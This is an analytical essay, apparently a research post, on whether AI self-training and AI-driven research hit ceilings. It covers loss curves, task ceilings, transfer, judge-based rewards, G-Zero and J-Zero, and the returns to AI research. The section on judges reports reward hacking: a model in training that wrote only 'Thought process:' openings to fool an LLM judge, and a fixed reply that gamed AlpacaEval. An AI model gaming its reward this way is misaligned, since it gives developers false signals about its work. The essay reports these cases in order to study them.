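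They then trained models on combinations of recipes and collections. The training texts differed, so comparing losses on one fixed dataset would have been unfair. Instead, they compared the models' average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

A model trained on text from 2025 needed 12.0 times less computing power to reach the same score as one trained on text from 2019. Newer recipes reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other, and adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Together they therefore reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of about 44 in six years, or nearly half every year.

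However, the largest of these training runs used $10^{19}$ operations, around two million times less than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Patel and Han point out that small models benefit more from careful data selection, because they have little room for useless text. A large model may do better with a bigger, messier dataset than with a small, clean one repeated dozens of times. The experiment also undervalues methods that mainly help by making enormous training runs possible. For example, a method that keeps a run on 100,000 chips from failing has no benefit in a run that needs only a few chips.

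The choice of benchmarks may also favour recent text collections. Their developers choose filters by how well the resulting models score on tests, often tests much like these benchmarks. Some of the factor of 12 could therefore come from text that resembles exam questions.

If the result does hold for large models, it raises a concern about P4, because developers can filter a fixed stock of text only so well and can get most of the gain from collecting the whole internet only once. Patel and Han did not test model-written text. They warn that pretraining progress would stall if such text helps only a little, though they have no particular reason to expect this. They also mention a counterargument from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that choosing text is well suited to automation, since an AI system can train small models on many different selections and keep the one that works best.

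### OpenAI's loss curve

Until November 2026, outsiders had to guess whether pretraining at the leading companies was slowing down. OpenAI's figures now partly answer that question. Mowshowitz notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. It then fell quickly from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, and was lower still for an unreleased model.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the progress of the previous three years would take about five months.

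The scaling law gives no reason to expect this. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above $E$ shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly fall in loss should slowly get smaller. Something other than steady growth in computing power must therefore have happened.

AI systems may have started doing much of the research. OpenAI and Anthropic both use their models heavily for this work, and METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But a doubling is much less than a factor of seven. If AI had doubled the speed of pretraining research and nothing else had changed, one would expect a fall of about 0.044 a year. (The comparison is rough, because METR's estimate is for a different company and measures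 ability, not loss.)

Accumulated human ideas and computing power could explain much of the rest. While OpenAI kept building on GPT-4o's base model, a chart of its base models was bound to look flat. Meanwhile, its researchers presumably kept finding better methods, and its supply of chips kept growing. A new base model could then use several years of better methods and added chips at once.

GPT-4.5 supports this explanation. OpenAI released it in February 2025, and it predicted text clearly better than GPT-4o, but it was large and expensive to run. The GPT-5 models that followed had higher losses, until GPT-5.5 roughly matched it. A better predictor was possible, so the three flat years on the chart partly reflect a decision to sell cheaper models and use the computing power for reinforcement learning.

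If a backlog is the whole explanation, the average rate over the full period is a better guide to the future than either line. Together, the two lines fall by roughly 0.2 in about four years, or 0.05 a year, which is about twice the slow rate and a third of the fast one.

### Could the acceleration be an error of measurement?

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. With only 13 models, a few unusual results could also shift the slopes and the date when the lines meet.

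One possible problem is that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens. GPT-4o's newer system generally produces fewer, longer tokens than GPT-4's. Suppose a file has 1,000 old tokens and a model's losses on them add up to 900, an average of 0.90. If the new system needs only 950 tokens and the next model predicts the file equally well, the average rises to about 0.95. Without a correction, this change would hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It could make the slow period look slower than it was, but it wouldn't cause the fall in 2026.

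A more serious worry is that the test set consists of code. Recent models train on more code than older ones, so they might have become much better at predicting code without improving as much on other text. OpenAI's code could be especially easy to predict if the company's earlier models helped write some of it, since a new model may already predict its predecessors' style well.

Ivanov found some evidence against the general form of this objection. For 19 open models, he measured loss on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, all newer than the models' training data. The three measures were strongly correlated, and using one instead of another hardly changed his results. But OpenAI developed none of these models, and none of the code came from the company that built the model being tested, so his results don't rule out a peculiarity of OpenAI's test set.

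Anthropic published its own loss curve in December 2026. Kaplan shows loss falling over time at both companies. As oaoage explains, each company tested its models on its own code, so only the slopes can be compared. Anthropic's curve was also flat for a while, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Both curves flattened at around the same time, which is easier to explain by the companies' shared turn to reinforcement learning than by a quirk in one company's data.

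OpenAI's loss fell fastest in 2026, the first year Villalobos and colleagues thought the stock of good text might be used up. This makes it less likely that the two companies had been running out of it. OpenAI either found more text or learned to get more out of the same text. A shortage could still come, and it may come sooner in subjects where models can't write and check their own practice material as easily as they can in programming.

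Most plausibly, a backlog and AI-assisted research both contributed, and measurement problems exaggerate the contrast without creating it. To help separate the causes, Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the new models lie on the old curve, OpenAI simply used more chips. If they lie well below it, the company's methods or data improved. Time will also help distinguish a backlog from faster research, because only the backlog should run out.

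### Why a small fall in loss can matter a lot

OpenAI's loss has fallen by only about 0.2 since GPT-3.5. That raises the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token by 22%, for example from 40% to 49%. Over the same period, the models became far more capable. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam and GPT-4 in the top tenth. By late 2026, an OpenAI model had fully solved more than 200 open problems in mathematics. Much of the later improvement came from reinforcement learning, but that training also started from better base models.

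Small differences add up over a long text. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. Over 1,000 tokens, the difference in total loss is 28, so GPT-4.5 gives a typical passage of that length a probability

$$e^{28} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{12}$$

times as high. Nobody needs a model to reproduce one exact passage, so this is not a measure of ability. But it does show how much an average per token can conceal, in the same way that a small improvement in each step of a proof can make a large difference to the chance of completing it.

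Loss also gives every token equal weight, although some tokens matter far more than others. In a program, most tokens are easy to predict, such as a closing bracket or a variable name that has just appeared. Suppose that one token in 1,000 depends on understanding what the program is for, and that a new model raises its probability from 1% to 50%. The average loss falls by only

$$\frac{\ln(0.50/0.01)}{1000} \approx 0.004$$

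which is about two months' progress at OpenAI's slow rate. A model could gain a valuable ability and the loss would hardly register it. The opposite can happen too, and a model that learns OpenAI's habits of indentation lowers its loss on this test without becoming any more useful.

Diminishing returns in loss are therefore weak evidence of diminishing returns in ability. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Forecasting which particular abilities will appear is much harder. Mowshowitz reports that when OpenAI published its chart, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which level of loss. The next fall of 0.1 might bring the abilities that current models lack, or just better predictions of details that nobody cares about.

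### Chips, electricity and money

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), it concluded that a training run of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, about as large a step as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Electricity was the tightest limit, followed by the supply of advanced chips.

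Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (2025) later estimated that the largest training runs would need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected five AI data centres to reach one gigawatt during 2026, and growing from there to the 2030 estimate would take two to four more doublings. If no single site has enough power, companies can spread a run over several sites, but they need fast connections between the sites.

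Training costs are also rising steeply. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, it would pass $1 billion by 2027. So far, investors have been willing to pay. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned about $500 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it on data centres. After another tenfold increase, this spending would equal a large share of the world economy, so it can't keep growing at this pace for many years unless AI also increases economic output.

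In theory, developers would run short of text before they ran short of chips. The largest version of Llama 3.1 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Scaling it up to $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations in the proportions that the scaling law recommends would require about 1,000 trillion tokens with the re-estimated constants, or 1,700 trillion with the original ones. Four passes through a stock of 300 trillion tokens are roughly equivalent to one pass through 1,100 trillion. That would be just enough for the lower estimate and much too little for the higher one, even if the developer could obtain the whole stock.

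Better methods loosen all of these limits. If the computing power needed for a given result kept halving every year, five years of progress would have the same effect as having 32 times as many chips. Existing resources therefore probably allow several more generations of base models, though not an unlimited number, and that may be enough for the weaker conclusion. Pretraining must also share its chips with reinforcement learning and paying customers, and a loop that needs a new base model every round would have to wait weeks or months for each one.

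## Which tasks have ceilings, and whether gains spread

P5 is the premise that the first four premises hold for every task. Most of the evidence for those four comes from games, puzzles, programming and mathematics, where a rule or a program can check the answer. P5 could be true if self-training also works for tasks that no program can check, or if the abilities a model gains from checkable tasks carry over to the rest. In either case, performance can reach a task ceiling, a level it can't pass.

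### Four kinds of ceiling

Sometimes errors in a test limit how high a model can score. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, rechecked part of MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. In virology, they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked. When the answer key is wrong, a model loses the mark for giving the right answer, so even one that knew every answer in virology could not get a perfect score. Removing this ceiling requires a better test rather than more self-training.

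A task can also have a ceiling of its own. Nobody can beat a perfect player at noughts and crosses, and nobody can predict a fair coin. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. If an event has probability $p$ given everything that anyone could know, a forecaster who says $f$ has an expected score of

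$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

A perfect forecaster makes the last term zero, but $p(1-p)$ remains. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.09 for an event with a 90% probability, and training cannot lower it. This doesn't refute P5, because human experts face the same limit and the strict conclusion requires a system to beat them only where that is possible.

The training signal is a more serious problem. Suppose a judge can tell a bad translation from a good one but not a good one from a superb one. If $Q$ is a translation's true quality and the judge can't detect differences above some level $c$, its score is in effect $\min(Q, c)$. Once the quality of all a model's translations exceeds $c$, they get the same score and training has nothing to reinforce. More rounds with the same judge won't help, so a closed loop can raise this ceiling only if its judge improves along with its answers.

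Lastly, a model may lack access to the facts or experiments that a task requires. Suppose a new drug damages the liver of one patient in 10,000. Researchers would have to give the drug to about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A closed loop can't produce the data from those patients, however long it runs. Self-training with an external checker can get the data if the checker is an experiment, but only as fast as the experiment runs.

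Only the training signal and limited access can hold a model below human experts. For example, a doctor can examine the patient and a good critic can recognise a great novel, even if the model can do neither.

### How regularly tasks improve with scale

Pretraining loss falls smoothly as models grow, but it is an average over all kinds of text. Scores on individual tasks are much less regular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study and asked how many closely followed a simple curve such as

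$$y = a e^{cx} + b$$

where $y$ is the score on a task and $x$ measures how badly the model predicts text. Only 18 did, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse as prediction improved, changed direction, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In one, the model has to end the sentence "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder", presumably because they had learned the proverb better. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei et al., 2023) tested even larger models on 11 such tasks. Scores rose again on six and kept falling on four, so a decline over one range of model sizes is weak evidence of a ceiling.

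Some of the irregularity comes from how the experiments were set up. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks that appeared in two studies. One common-sense test had a clean trend in one study but changed direction in the other, where the questions had fewer answer choices. Another test seemed to have no trend, but only because the models in that study were too similar.

Researchers at Apple are more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion weights and found that scores on 12 benchmarks fit

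$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $Q$ is accuracy after a correction for guessing and $C$ is training compute. Whenever compute grows by enough to halve the left side, accuracy becomes its own square root, for example from 25% to 50%, then 71%, then 84%. They fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times the compute. The predictions were off by about two points on average.

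However, this formula can't reveal a ceiling below 100%, because its maximum is fixed at 100%. The paper offers a variant for benchmarks with faulty questions. The fit also left out runs that scored within five points of chance, so it doesn't cover the flat stretch before a sudden improvement.

Irregular trends may still be predictable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) agrees that some tasks improve steadily while others level off or get worse. To predict these trends, it trains a small neural network on the past scores of many models instead of choosing a formula in advance. On 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by 2.0 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. A review of this research, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), reports that loss tracks ability well if the pretraining data stays the same. So when a task doesn't improve with scale, the pretraining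 data may be part of the reason.

These studies mostly concern pretraining. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied what models can do after further training, which is more relevant to P5. They gathered scores for about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 and estimated how well the best 2% do at a given size. Over that period, the estimate for models with 13 billion weights rose from 3% to 94% on hard competition mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, which depends much more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead.

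Better training can make a small model excellent at mathematics, but it can't make up for facts the model never stored. This limit, the access ceiling, takes effect first in subjects where people look things up.

### Whether practice at mathematics helps with anything else

Self-training works best in mathematics and programming. If those gains spread to other tasks, P5 could be true even of tasks that nobody can check. The evidence on whether they spread is mixed.

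Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that do well in mathematics and found that most had not improved elsewhere. They then trained one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone. Training it to imitate a larger model's solutions lowered its instruction-following score from 69.2% to 42.3%, while reinforcement learning on the same problems improved its scores on every other benchmark they tried.

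*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports a similar experiment with the same base model and mathematics problems from the same collection, and another with Google's Gemma 3 12B. The table gives scores before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone:

| Benchmark | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* | Gemma, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* |
|---|---|---|---|
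| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Healthcare exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 → 40.2 | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Detecting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |
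| Using software tools (ToolUse) | not tested | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

Both Qwen experiments found gains in programming and science, but their results conflict on instructions and false statements. In planning, the same base model scored 10.7% in one study and 54.3% in the other, so most of the 55-point gain probably comes from learning to give answers in the form the test required. The true gain is probably nearer 12 points. Most of Gemma's scores in the table barely changed or fell. The exception is tool use, which is one of the skills Qwen got worse at. Gemma's score also rose from 52.3 to 78.6 on CoQA, a benchmark outside the table that tests answering questions in a conversation.

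*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* suggests an explanation: training changes which strategies a model prefers. On 240 questions, the average number of different strategies in 16 attempts fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training on mathematics. For one programming problem, the original model tried three methods, while the trained model used binary search every time. Such a preference helps if it suits the new task and hurts if it displaces the strategy the task needs.

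The best result for P5 is on BoxNet, a planning puzzle. Qwen solved 34% of the puzzles at least once in 1,024 attempts before training on mathematics, and 51% afterwards. When the training also included programming, it solved 67%. Training in one subject can therefore extend what a model can do in another, not just make it more reliable.

Other studies find that some subjects benefit much more than others from training on different subjects. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), mathematics, programming and science improved with training on other subjects, but logic, simulation and questions about tables improved little. *When Domains Interact* (2026) also found that training on other subjects hardly affected logic and puzzles. The results of *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) partly conflict with these, because training on mathematics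 improved performance on puzzles but often made programming worse.

The subjects that gained little in the cross-domain study are also less common in pretraining text. This suggests that transfer mostly brings out abilities the model already learned in pretraining. If so, transfer will help least with unusual tasks, which are the ones where P5 depends on it most.

Gains from closed loops can spread to harder versions of the same task. Qi and colleagues trained a model on small logic puzzles, and over three rounds its score on larger puzzles, about six to eight people, rose from 10.3% to 19.7%. One closed round followed by one round with known answers reached 30.2%. Their closed loops on ordinary reasoning problems brought modest gains, and some scores fell.

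### Scoring work that no program can check

If transfer isn't enough, developers need a training signal for essays, advice and other open-ended work. One option is a rubric, a list of specific things a good answer should contain. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give five points for telling the person to call an ambulance and two for asking about other symptoms. A language model checks the answer against each item, and the reward is the share of points earned.

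In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained a model this way. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, it scored up to about 30% higher in relative terms than a model trained with a judge that gave only an overall mark. This result may overstate the benefit, because HealthBench also uses rubrics.

Rubrics make a judge's work easier, but they contain only what their writers thought of. An answer that meets every item gets full marks, so a better answer can't score higher. This puts a ceiling on the training signal at roughly the level of the person who wrote the rubric. A model could write harder rubrics as it improves, but it would have to know what a better answer contains.

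A judge can also be wrong, and training will find its mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model as the "true" standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then trained language models to please the imitations. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original, the true score followed

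$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

For $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the true score peaks at $d \approx 2.7$ and falls back to its starting value at $d \approx 7.4$. The imitation's score keeps rising for much longer, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress. The true score peaked higher when the imitation was larger or trained on more data.

Some language-model judges reward replies that don't answer the question. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many judges accept an answer consisting only of a colon or an opening such as "Thought process:". The researchers noticed this when a model in training stopped solving problems and wrote only such openings. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng and colleagues wrote a single fixed reply that ignored the question. It won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval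 2.0, where a language model chooses the better of two answers.

### G-Zero and J-Zero

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a method meant to keep self-training going on open-ended tasks without a judge. One copy of a model writes a request and a short hint, and another copy answers the request with and without the hint. Training makes the answer written with the hint more likely, so that the model eventually does as well without a hint.

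To choose requests, G-Zero measures how much the hint changes the model's view of its own unaided answer, $a_1, \dots, a_T$:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\ln p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \ln p(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\right]$$

Here $q$ is the request and $h$ is the hint. The copy that writes requests gets a higher reward when $\delta$ is higher. In the pairs the researchers kept for training, $\delta$ was around 0.05, so the hint made a typical token of the old answer about 5% less likely.

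The weakness is that $\delta$ measures change, not improvement, and a misleading hint can also make a model abandon its answer. The researchers trained only on pairs in the lower half of $\delta$, partly because a very high value may mean the hint gives the answer away. But nothing in the loop confirms that the new answer is better.

The gains were small. After two rounds, the average of seven scores rose from 34.0% to 35.4% for a Qwen model and from 42.8% to 43.9% for a Llama model. On AlpacaEval, judged by a larger Qwen model, the Llama model's win rate rose from 24.1% to 27.9%, but the Qwen model's fell slightly. The Qwen model's score on the 2025 AIME competition rose from 7.2% to 12.4%, although less than a fifth of the first round's training pairs involved mathematics or programming. This is some evidence of transfer from open-ended work to mathematics, but the test has only 30 problems,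 and the gain is equivalent to solving fewer than two more of them.

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, train a judge inside the loop. A challenger writes requests that the solver answers badly, the solver learns to get higher marks, and the judge then trains on pairs of answers. The judge doesn't decide which answer in a pair is better, because that would reinforce its own mistakes. The order comes from how the answers arose:

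- The solver's answer ranks above the challenger's, because only the solver has practised answering.
- An answer that the models assemble from solutions to smaller parts of the task ranks above the solver's answer to the whole task at once.

These assumptions are plausible but not always true. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair. In the first round, it preferred the assembled answer only 21% of the time, so most of those labels were probably wrong. From the fourth round on, it preferred it more than half the time, and later 70% to 80% of the time. Its agreement with the solver-over-challenger pairs fell from 88% to about 66%, so those pairs became less reliable as the pairs with assembled answers became more reliable.

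J-Zero kept improving for all ten rounds, whereas R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two in the same study. For a model with four billion weights, the results were:

| | Before training | Ten rounds, fixed judge | Ten rounds, improving judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with checkable answers | 44.9 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| Open-ended tasks | 9.6 | 16.4 | 20.8 |

With the fixed judge, J-Zero stopped improving after about three rounds, as expected if the training signal has a ceiling. Training the judge raised that ceiling, but the fixed judge still produced about 60% of the gain on open-ended tasks. The fixed judge was a reward model that other researchers had trained on preference data curated with human help, so J-Zero isn't a strict closed loop.

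It's also unclear how much better the writing became, because language models judged all the open-ended answers. Most of the gain was on AlpacaEval, where the win rate rose from 6.2% to 28.6%. Zheng and colleagues showed with their fixed reply that a model can win on AlpacaEval without being any good, though J-Zero's models didn't train against AlpacaEval's judge. On the creative writing prompts of another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the score rose only from 0.9% to 2.2%. J-Zero is good evidence that a judge can improve inside a loop, but its models still write far worse than good human writers.

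### Facts that a model half knows

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied the generation–verification gap for facts. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight small open models on sentences stating them. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to other facts, recognition also lasted longer than production.

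The researchers found the same pattern in leading models by asking about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. Asked for the score of a basketball game from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If it were equally good at judging its own answers, filtering would raise the share of correct ones from 50% to

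$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.80}{0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.12} \approx 87\%$$

This is probably too optimistic, because the wrong scores came from the researchers, and a model has more trouble detecting its own mistakes. Song and colleagues found almost no benefit when models filtered their own answers to factual questions. Still, self-training could plausibly make a model more reliable on facts it gets right only some of the time.

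Reasoning can't recover facts that a model has barely seen. The models never fully learned any year's lottery numbers, and more reasoning hardly improved their recall, because winning numbers can't be deduced. A search engine can find them in seconds, so the access ceiling on public facts limits a closed loop but not a model with tools.

Outdated facts are a subtler problem. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the small models gave the new answer but accepted both versions as correct. A model with this flaw could approve outdated answers as training data for its successor.

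### How models compare with people outside mathematics

**Medical diagnosis.** In October 2026, Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard published cases, compared with 36% for doctors who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. A Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), adds that there were 304 hard cases and that doctors without references solved 22%.

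The doctors were generalists, though. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) notes that specialists or whole teams normally handle such cases, and that the study didn't include them. The system therefore outperformed good general doctors, but we don't know whether it beats the best experts. IT之家 also reports that much of the improvement came from better underlying models, and that Microsoft's panel added to it.

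No ceiling seems to limit the system in the simulation. In a hospital, access to information might limit it, because somebody has to notice that a patient is limping before the system can reason about it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation also did not establish how the system affects patient outcomes. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital on a study of real patients.

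**Forecasting world events.** The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares models with people on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In October 2025, superforecasters led with a Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model. The institute extrapolated that models would catch up around the end of 2026.

Every forecasting question eventually gets an exact answer, so the training signal is excellent but slow. Developers can speed it up by training a model on past events that happened after its pretraining data ends. Chance will eventually limit further progress, for models and superforecasters alike. A model may also lack access to private information, such as what a diplomat heard over dinner.

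**Literary writing.** *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short passages that models and trained writers wrote in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human passages when the models had only instructions and examples. After the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the model's passages.

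This suggests that current models can write excellent short passages. But the improvement came from human books rather than self-training, and imitating a great author is easier than becoming one. For whole novels, the training signal is probably the limit, because a reader needs days to judge a novel, readers disagree, and a model judge may reward whatever sounds literary.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as animations, architectural drawings and games. The best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of them. In December 2025, however, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 71% of comparisons on GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations.

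Both figures are about a year old, so 2.5% is a poor guide to what current agents can do. The gap between them is more interesting, since GDPval's tasks are mostly self-contained documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the freelance projects were longer and often required the agent to inspect a video or a 3D model. Clients can tell whether they like the result, and their judgments could be used for training, but they are expensive to collect. None of the four ceilings looks permanent for this kind of work.

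**Physical manipulation.** The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported in November 2025 that its robots had learned from their own attempts at folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. People labelled the attempts as successes or failures and sometimes stepped in to correct the robot. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The company compared the robots with earlier versions of their software, not with human workers.

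Robots can already beat people at some physical tasks that computers simulate well. In *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kaufmann and colleagues describe Swift, a drone that trained mainly in simulation and won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Cloth and liquids are much harder to simulate, so robots that handle them need more real practice. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. A robot that took two minutes to make a cup of coffee would need almost 19 years to make as many attempts, though 1,000 robots could finish in a week. Progress on such tasks is limited by access to real practice, but money can buy more of it.

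### Whether one general skill could open the rest

An optimist can accept all of this and still defend P5, because a model may not need to train on every task if it has one skill that lets it learn the others. The best candidate is designing experiments. Experiments supply missing facts, which raises the access ceiling, and they can expose a judge's mistakes, which raises the ceiling of the training signal.

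Much of what larger models gain seems to be a single, broad ability. Zhang and colleagues looked for common factors behind scores on six benchmarks and found that three factors explained about 95% of the variation, but only one of them clearly rose with pretraining compute. All six benchmarks consist of written questions with known answers or rules that a program can check, so the result doesn't show whether the same factor extends to writing novels or fixing pipes.

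MAI-DxO offers more direct evidence on whether a system can choose what to find out, because ordering a medical test is a small experiment. It reached more correct diagnoses than the doctors and, according to IT之家, spent a half to a third as much. So a system can already make these choices better than trained generalists, at least when a simulation returns every result instantly.

Choosing experiments well can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose there are 1,024 possible explanations for a result. A careless experimenter who rules out a tenth of the remaining ones each time needs about 66 experiments, while one who always rules out half needs ten. If each experiment takes an hour, the better experimenter finishes in ten hours instead of 66. But if each is a five-year clinical trial, ten in a row take 50 years, and even running them all at once takes five. Better simulations could replace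 some trials, but researchers would first need real measurements to check the simulations.

A model could run blind trials of novels with thousands of readers and learn precisely which endings they prefer. This would probably make it better at pleasing those readers than any living author. But if critics disagreed with those readers, as in the earlier example of the sonnets, no experiment could settle whose standard is right.

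The optimist's reply therefore works best where experiments are quick and cheap and give clear results. Skill at designing experiments is also easiest to train in those areas. Machine learning fits unusually well, since a model can test a new training method on a few chips and measure the loss within hours.

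## When models also do the research on their successors

Each plateau described so far occurred with one training method, used on one model and one kind of problem. Developers often get past a plateau by changing the method. While pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic was nearly flat, both companies turned to reinforcement learning, and their models kept getting more capable.

The best reply to the evidence on saturation is that a capable enough model could devise new methods itself. When one method stopped producing gains, the model would devise another, and the resulting successor would be better at devising the next. Experiments would show whether each method works, so the model wouldn't have to rely on its own judgment.

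But new methods probably get harder to find. Progress will speed up if models get better at research faster than the remaining research gets harder, and slow down if they don't.

### A model of research and its returns

Economists have a standard way to describe this race. Let $S$ be software efficiency, meaning how much a developer can get out of a fixed number of chips, and let $R$ be cumulative research input, meaning all the research that anyone has done on the problem so far. If both start at 1, then

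$$S = R^{\,r}$$

The exponent $r$, the returns to research effort, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input $R$. If $r = 0.5$, $R$ has to quadruple before efficiency doubles. Ideas get harder to find in this model because each doubling of $R$ takes as much research as everything that came before it.

While people do the research, the yearly input depends on how many researchers a company can hire. Suppose instead that AI systems do all of it on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so

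$$\frac{dR}{dt} = kS$$

for some constant $k$. Each doubling of $S$ then needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the doubling before, but twice as many researchers are doing it. It therefore takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

times as long. This is less than 1 if $r$ is above 1 and more than 1 if $r$ is below 1. If the first doubling takes six months, the times are:

| | $r = 0.8$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.2$ |
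|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 7.1 months | 6 months | 5.3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 12 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 28.5 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| Ten doublings in total | 12.3 years | 5 years | 3.1 years |

With $r = 1.2$, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within about four and a half years. This is impossible because there must be some limit to what a chip can do, so the formula must eventually fail. But it could hold long enough to matter a great deal, since ten doublings are about a thousandfold improvement.

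In the column for $r = 0.8$, efficiency still grows without limit, roughly with the fourth power of time, and reaches the same thousandfold improvement nine years later. Returns below 1 therefore don't imply a ceiling, unlike a gain ratio that stays constant below 1. So $r$ matters much less for whether models ever become superhuman than for whether there is an explosion.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate $r$ by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of research input. If efficiency doubles every 12 months and cumulative input doubles every 15, then $r$ is 1.25. Both growth rates are hard to measure. Companies rarely publish how much research they do, and estimates of how quickly software improves depend on the task and the size of the model.

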